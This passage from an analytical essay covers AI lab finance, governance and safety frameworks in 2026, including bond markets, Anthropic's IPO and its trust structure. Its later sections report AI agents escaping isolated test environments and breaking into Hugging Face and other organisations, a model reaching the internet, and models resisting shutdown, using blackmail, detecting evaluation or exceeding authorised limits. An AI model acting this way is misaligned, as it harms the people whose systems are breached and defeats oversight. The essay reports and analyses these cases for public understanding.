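So yields fell mainly when a model suggested that AI was advancing faster than forecasters had thought. A second test, which shifts the whole series of yields backwards and forwards in time, gave weaker results: 8 per cent for all the releases in the shorter window and 15 per cent in the longer one. There were only thirty releases, and half came in 2025, when the periods around them overlapped heavily. The pattern is suggestive but could still be partly chance.

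The fall is also the opposite of what the formula predicts if faster AI means more growth or more danger. With a γ of 2, the fall after an average release would mean that investors either expected 0.049 percentage points less growth a year or had lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters.

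The second reading is hard to believe. The reductions over 30 releases add up to 2.93 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of an extreme outcome at least that high. At that rate, such an outcome would be more likely than not within thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay on the same date. A change in extinction risk cannot alter the ratio between their prices, but the ratio did move for long-term bonds, so such a change cannot be the whole explanation.

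#### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have suggested ways good news about AI could lower yields. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which the gains from AI go mainly to shareholders. In his main case, growth jumps from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen partly because workers who fear for their wages save more. Ricardo Caballero's explanation is that the rich save a larger part of their income than other people and would have more to save after an AI boom.

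*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron with Hanno Lustig, suggests that investors expect more growth. Growth would bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation, because the cost of insuring against a US government default did not fall consistently around the releases.

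A disaster that left survivors could also lower yields, because people who feared being poor afterwards would want safe savings now. People who expected extinction would have no use for savings. If investors feared both outcomes, the two effects could partly cancel out and leave interest rates roughly where they were.

How yields respond also seems to depend on the type of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download and fell around the release of models that can't be downloaded. None of the explanations above obviously predicts that difference.

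Investors seem to take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously. But the study gives no usable estimate of extinction risk, because the fall in yields is consistent with lower growth, higher growth, or more inequality. Share prices were even less informative, since neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases.

### What Anthropic's share sale revealed

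Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation. It also warned that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them, as CBS News reported.

Some investors had seen a similar warning weeks earlier, in a leaked draft that devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks. Anthropic was then seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. On 18 November it sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days before. The Tech Portal reported that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued.

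The valuation had therefore fallen by about a quarter since early October, but there were plenty of ordinary reasons. The Nasdaq, the exchange where many technology companies trade, had dropped more than 11 per cent. After the midterm elections, investors expected the new Congress to be stricter with AI companies, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nvidia, which had helped finance much of the industry, had removed its longtime chief executive.

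Anthropic's results also mattered. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, and its revenue growth slowed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the estimate of the company's value in prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent on the revenue figure. Traders could profit from being right about the company's value because, unlike with a bet on extinction, they would be alive to collect.

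Investors asked for seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer. On 19 November the shares closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq fell 2.2 per cent. They slipped that evening, which Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha, in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*, blamed on the high valuation and new competition, including an AI agent announced by Apple. The next day the shares fell 8.77 per cent to $88.65, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*. They were still 6.8 per cent above the offer price.

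Investors in the sale put more than $100 billion into Anthropic despite an explicit warning about human extinction, but this does not show that they thought the warning was false. A buyer who put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent could still prefer the company's shares to a bond, because the bond would be just as worthless if everyone died. Another buyer might have treated the warning as a legal precaution, since companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can identify.

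Anthropic's bonds are no more revealing than shares. If AI kills everyone, Mowshowitz wrote, "the stock and the bond perform identically". He reported that Anthropic's riskier debt yielded about 8.5 per cent, roughly 3.5 points more than US government bonds. Lenders want the higher yield mainly because Anthropic might go bankrupt while the government keeps paying. The risk of extinction adds nothing to the gap, because neither borrower would repay its debts if everyone died.

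### Dangers that do lower a share price

Prices reflect the risk of a disaster much better when some investors would survive it. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, shares fell further in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles in Cuba. An investor who sold those shares and bought less exposed ones could hope to survive an attack and be better off for having switched.

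Investors would survive most accidents at an AI laboratory and could sell their shares afterwards. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, so the company could quickly lose a lot of business if its model broke into a client's computers. If such an accident lowered the share price by 5 per cent, a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $75 billion in value, whereas the maximum fine under California's AI law is $1 million. The average employee, with $44 million of shares, would lose $2.2 million, which is a strong reason to prevent accidents that outsiders would notice.

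Unlisted companies can suffer too. OpenAI postponed its share sale after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. California sued OpenAI over the attack in the week that Anthropic's shares began trading.

Investors can also value a company less for being careful. Suppose Anthropic spends three months testing a model that would have added a fifth to its quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The delay costs $3.4 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the company's value. The loss is modest unless customers move to a rival and stay there. If the test also removes a 10 per cent chance of the $75 billion accident, it saves $7.5 billion on average, and shareholders should welcome it.

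Now suppose the test prevents no accident of that kind but cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Investors who noticed would pay about 0.1 per cent more for every share and bond in the world. Anthropic's value would therefore rise by $1.5 billion, but it would fall by $3.4 billion because of the delay, so the test would lower its share price.

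## Who can overrule investors inside the laboratories

A safety test that protects everyone can lower a laboratory's share price. Whether the laboratory runs the test depends partly on who can overrule the shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both set up bodies to do this, and in 2023 OpenAI's board tried to use its power.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The cap was so high that it would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but investors who had reached it would have gained nothing from further risks.

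OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits, and Altman had helped design the arrangement. Formally, the board could stop a release or dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion and would probably have collapsed if the company fell apart. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker,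 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The directors never gave the staff a detailed reason, and an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust. Nobody knows what the staff would have done if the board had shown them a test in which a model tried to escape. But although the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, it could not keep him out, because the people who made OpenAI valuable could leave within a week.

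### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

OpenAI dropped its profit cap next. The Japanese company SoftBank had no vote on the restructuring, but when it agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it kept the right to cut the sum to as little as $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation without a cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the plan on several conditions:

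- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The committee has a clear legal power to stop a release, which most outside overseers of AI lack.

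However, the boards of the foundation and OpenAI had nearly the same members when the arrangement began, so the foundation would mostly have been overruling its own directors. The foundation also gains from OpenAI's growth. A delay that reduced the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation about $13 billion that it could have given to good causes. The committee would still need the staff to accept its decision.

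### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic has the same legal form. Delaware law requires the company's directors to weigh profit, its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they would have had a duty to sell, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account.

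The law protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against safety, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who fears dying in an AI disaster cannot sue on these grounds without becoming a shareholder.

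### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic added two special shares to this legal form. Neither pays its holder anything.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that its trustees use to choose directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees. They include Neil Shah, who works in global health; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

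Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the second share through a company called Founder LLC. That share always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues, so public shareholders can never have a majority.

Press reports often say that the trust elects four of the seven directors. La Nación's account of the prospectus shows that the fourth seat is less secure than the other three:

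| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

The committee must also consent before anyone can remove the director in the fourth seat, and the founders will probably control the committee, according to La Nación. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to make board nominations. But Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

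#### Who could stop a release

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, but Daniela's brother Dario, the chief executive, wants to release it. The trustees can advise him to wait but cannot order him to, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss him directly either. The board could order him to wait or dismiss him, but either would take four votes. The trustees can replace any of their own three directors with people who would vote to wait. The director in the fourth seat would then have the deciding vote, and the trustees could not replace that person without the committee's consent.

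Even a temporary vacancy on the board could matter. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026 and that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive settle tied votes. Amodei, as chief executive, would therefore have decided a three-to-three vote. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston points out that the trust had chosen a majority of the directors only since April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

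Investors who wanted to force a release would have a harder time, because they cannot outvote the founders, and Google and Amazon hold shares that normally carry no vote. Their best chance would be a split among the founders. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that those votes generally follow the votes of the public shareholders. A three-to-three split with one abstention could therefore let investors decide.

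#### Who could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive shares that vote only on a few special matters, with votes allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Pledging stock reduces an employee's own interest in the share price, but she may still want her charity to receive as much as possible.

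Before the listing, nobody outside Anthropic could tell how secure the trust was. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an older charter, concluded that the company could not take away the trust's powers without the trust's consent. The LessWrong post found no way around the trust in the later charter either, but its author presumed there was one in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

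The founders' power will probably end eventually. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the special share without payment after a further 450 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the whole period at about three years. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and public shareholders would elect the others. KSL adds that only about a third of the directors would then come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover.

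### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American laboratories have no comparable body. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind has internal safety reviewers, but executives at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, can overrule them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which give them just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, although he owns about an eighth of its shares.

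Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, and SpaceX now owns the company. SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Zuckerberg and Musk could each stop a release whatever other investors wanted, and so could Page and Brin if they acted together. But nobody inside these companies could force them to. Alphabet and Meta could afford a pause more easily than Anthropic could, because most of their income comes from advertising. Yet these two have no safeguards against investors, while the laboratories that depend most on selling models have the most elaborate ones.

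### Pressure from people without votes

OpenAI's board lost to people who had no say in choosing it, and the same could happen at Anthropic, where staff also hold valuable shares. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, but most had to keep the rest for up to 180 days. An employee with the average holding of $44 million could sell $4.4 million at once, leaving nearly $40 million tied to the share price. A pause announced during those months would have hurt staff while they could not sell their remaining shares.

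A laboratory can reduce this pressure by letting staff sell shares early. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 per cent of the shares held by staff who had been there at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An engineer with $2 million in the bank is in a better financial position to object to a release or resign over it.

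During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, TIME reported. His answer was reassuring for an investor who feared losing a successful chief executive overnight, but it should be less reassuring to someone who wants the trust to be able to stop a reckless one.

Customers and future investors also have influence. In its prospectus, Anthropic ties sales to new models and describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Many customers can stop spending at any time. When Dario Amodei called in September for slower development, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion of value in two days. Share prices recovered partly because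 he and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. Both men evidently felt that they had to reassure the market even without a shareholder vote.

### Bills that fall due during a pause

Suppliers have a firmer hold on Anthropic because it has signed contracts to pay them about $895.4 billion, including $69.8 billion within 12 months. An earlier Los Angeles Times count of about $500 billion included $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI subsidiary, $114.5 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Google and SpaceX also build rival models, so if Anthropic paused alone, it would still be paying two of the companies most likely to overtake it.

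Anthropic owes this money whether or not it pauses, so the cost of pausing is the lost sales. The contracts make those losses harder to bear because the company cannot cut its bills to match. Suppose a pause halved yearly sales from $68 billion, the rate in the third quarter of 2026, to $34 billion. If Anthropic rented its computers by the month, it could give up half of them and save about $35 billion, which would make up for the lost sales. With fixed contracts, it has to cover the whole $34 billion from its savings.

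A partly invented example can illustrate how long those savings could last. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and its listing raised another $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares to other companies. This example assumes that Anthropic starts with the total, about $239 billion before fees, and raises no more money. It pays $70 billion for computing in the first year and the remaining $826 billion in equal amounts over the next nine years, or about $92 billion a year. Staff and everything else cost $20 billion a year. The table shows what would be left if Anthropic released no new models.

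| End of year | Sales stay at $68 billion | Sales fall to $34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $217 billion | $183 billion |
| 2 | $173 billion | $105 billion |
| 3 | $129 billion | $27 billion |
| 4 | $85 billion | Nothing |

Anthropic could afford to pause for a year, even if it lost half its sales. A pause of several years would be much riskier financially. From the second year, it would need about $112 billion in annual sales to break even, roughly 65 per cent more than its third-quarter pace, so its contracts commit it to growing.

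Once Anthropic has paid for its chips, using them to train a more powerful model adds little to its costs. It could use the same chips for safety research, but that would bring in less money.

If Anthropic ran out of cash, its suppliers and lenders could take it to a bankruptcy court. Because their claims are fixed, they would want whatever arrangement repaid them, and the court might approve the sale of Anthropic's models to the highest bidder. The founders' 50.1 per cent would then matter very little. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's directors must keep following its public purpose even if the trust's share passes to someone who does not support it, but a company that bought only the models would not have to follow that purpose.

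### Patient founders and unchecked founders

Anthropic's defenders can say that it prepared for this by raising far more money than it has spent. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market. Founders can do this more easily when investors cannot dismiss them. The prospectus warns shareholders that the company's structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term. Seven people who have worked together for years also share control, so a founder who became reckless would need at least three others to agree to use the special share.

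This is an advantage over a company that investors could take over after two bad quarters. But shareholders sometimes want more caution than managers do. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on the subject. Zuckerberg's votes had protected him from those investors as well as from those who wanted quicker profits.

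The Los Angeles Times calls the Anthropic founders' control "impregnable" and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders no longer cared enough about safety. Gadinis expects public disclosure to help, since a listed company has to answer more questions. Disclosure would help most with problems that investors think will cost them money.

The founders are also large investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 246 million shares for each of them, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although the count includes stock options and some shares over which Dario Amodei has only voting rights. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would leave each with around $4 billion. The five trustees have little or no stake in the share price, but they cannot win a board vote without the director in the fourth seat.

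## What the laboratories did when safety cost them money

Outsiders need the power to stop a release only if a laboratory's managers won't stop it themselves. Since 2023 the laboratories have published rules about when they would hold a model back. In 2026 several of them had to decide whether to give up time or sales for safety, so there is now some conduct to compare with those rules.

### How a safety framework works

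A safety framework is a laboratory's own published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including all the leading American laboratories. The details differ, but most frameworks have four steps:

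1. The company sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. One example is giving a person with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.
2. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, test whether a model has that ability.
3. If it does, the framework requires certain safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons and security that would stop a thief from copying the model.
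4. Managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop training.

Suppose a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons. The company's rules allow its filters to miss one dangerous question in a thousand, but in tests they miss one in fifty. The company then has to improve the filters before it releases the model, whatever the delay costs. (These figures are invented.)

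Each step can go wrong. Frameworks mostly describe thresholds in words, so two careful people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Testing works only if the model shows what it can do, and Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its models may notice when they are being evaluated. It also warned that training can give a model abilities nobody planned, which the company might discover only once the model is on the market. Filters can block questions about weapons, but nobody has a safeguard that would reliably control a system much more capable than people.

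The final decision to release a model can also rest with people who want it released. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. It also found that outsiders could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

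### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked the safeguards its own rules required. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

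The company justified its decision by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research.

This argument has some force. In Li Gan's model of three racing laboratories, a slowdown by one alone reduces the danger much less than a rule that binds all three. A company that knows it would break an unconditional promise is also more honest if it withdraws the promise first.

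But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is most expensive, which is when a competitor is close behind. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, so the new condition will usually exempt it from pausing.

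The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled earlier promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked Anthropic to restore its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

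During the same months, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development, but no company offered to go first. Their support depended on several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

The frameworks improved in other ways. Google DeepMind added rules on manipulation, on models with the wrong aims, and on models used only inside the company. Meta described in more detail the risks it was looking for, and Anthropic committed to outside audits. The documents became fuller partly because of new laws in California and Europe. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for the Californian law and kept another that it follows, so a document required by law may not reveal much about what a company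 does.

### Independent gradings

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare the companies. It covers nine developers and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of them answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and those for two of the six areas. An A+ is worth 4.3 points.

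| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plan for controlling much more capable systems, its monitoring of its own models, and its research. It is the industry's weakest area. The reviewers thought the companies' best efforts, such as Anthropic's filters and Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, were "entirely inadequate".

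Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, unchanged from the previous edition. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The failing companies come from the United States, China and France, so bad grades are not limited to companies under one country's rules.

These grades partly reflect the institute's own outlook. A company gets credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Each reviewer could also decide how much weight to give each indicator. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

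In a narrower study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, scoring all twelve on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. In the December 2025 version, the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent.

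Both studies rely heavily on what companies write down. A laboratory could do more than its framework requires, or publish an excellent framework and ignore it when a rival launches a better model. The Future of Life Institute also stopped collecting evidence just before the summer of 2026, when several laboratories had to make expensive choices.

### Seven costly decisions in 2026

The companies presented all of these decisions as their own, and no regulator ordered any of them.

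| Decision | Trigger | What the company gave up | Could outsiders check? | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Strong hacking ability in tests | Early general sales | Yes, the public could not buy it | Before |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks of some training, and a later start for its largest run | The break-in, but not the pause | After |
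| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and some training environments | Its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks of this work | Not independently | After |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | An earlier launch | Not the reason | Before release |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days of work, and the model | Not independently | After a minor escape |
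| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | An October launch | The missing launch, but not the results | Before release |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | None, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Only through evaluators it admits | Before |

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is the clearest case of a company acting before an accident. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute says that companies judged systems this capable too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5. The US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security, so in this case the government was more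 cautious than the company.

OpenAI first paused training after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered one kind of training, in which a model practises tasks before its release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

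On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be cut off from the internet got online through a faulty network setting and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also decided not to resume training the model that had got online.

The second escape suggests that the first pause was too short. After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections its models could use to reach the internet, but kept some for routine jobs such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that when the company later had AI agents attack these remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost every one. The company decided to train its frontier models without any live internet access only after that test.

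Training models without internet access will keep costing OpenAI money. It had to build a large, searchable store of copied web pages for its models to practise on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the change would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He thought that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI adopted a less drastic version. Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

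OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed the company's own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within the limits of what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's post of 18 November, still gave Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. Holding it back was a real sacrifice, but customers would have disliked the same faults, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do it.

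Much less is public about Anthropic's decisions in the summer and about Meta's. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. In September, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay as evidence that companies could manage such problems by themselves, and suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Outsiders have little besides his account by which to judge the delay.

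On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

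#### Checking the companies' accounts

Outsiders can see whether a model has gone on sale, but a pause in training happens inside data centres they cannot enter. The companies have begun to give some outsiders access. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, and one, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of practice-based training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements came too late for the groups to verify the pauses of August and September.

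OpenAI has also published figures on its models' progress, using a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It hopes that laboratories will use a common measure to decide when they need stronger safeguards. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that nobody else can reproduce the figures, because they come from the company's private code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some kinds of improvement.

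### Agents that broke into other people's systems

The same companies let their agents do things that would have been crimes if a person had done them on purpose. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

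Other laboratories then searched their own records. Anthropic found that its agents had also escaped from a test area that was meant to be isolated, and Google and Meta reported problems too. Some of Anthropic's cases dated back to April, so for months the company did not know that its models had broken into other organisations and could not have stopped in response, whatever its safety framework required.

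More cases followed, and Reuters counted over 15 incidents involving OpenAI that became public within two months. The company disclosed some and outside researchers disclosed others. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed one when he told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI later apologised to Australia. In September it also disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and had visited the websites of two US government agencies, where it found no sign of a breach.

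Rob Bonta, the attorney general who brought California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims. Reuters counted far fewer incidents, but it covered a shorter period and only the cases that were public at the time.

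None of these incidents came close to killing anyone, as far as the public record shows. They are relevant to extinction risk because the systems pursued a goal by means their developers had not intended, and got round the barriers in their way. They also happened at laboratories that had published safety frameworks and received the highest grades in the industry.

### New models after calls to slow down

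In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. OpenAI, whose chief executive had backed Amodei's call, also released a new model on 22 September. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for computer security work, according to its *Safety* page.

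Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and he was asking for rules across the industry. Anthropic had presumably done most of the training for the September models before he wrote the essay, and releasing a finished model speeds up the race less than starting to train a stronger one. It would therefore be unfair to call the releases plain hypocrisy. Still, each one gave rivals a reason to release their own models and brought in money for more computing power.

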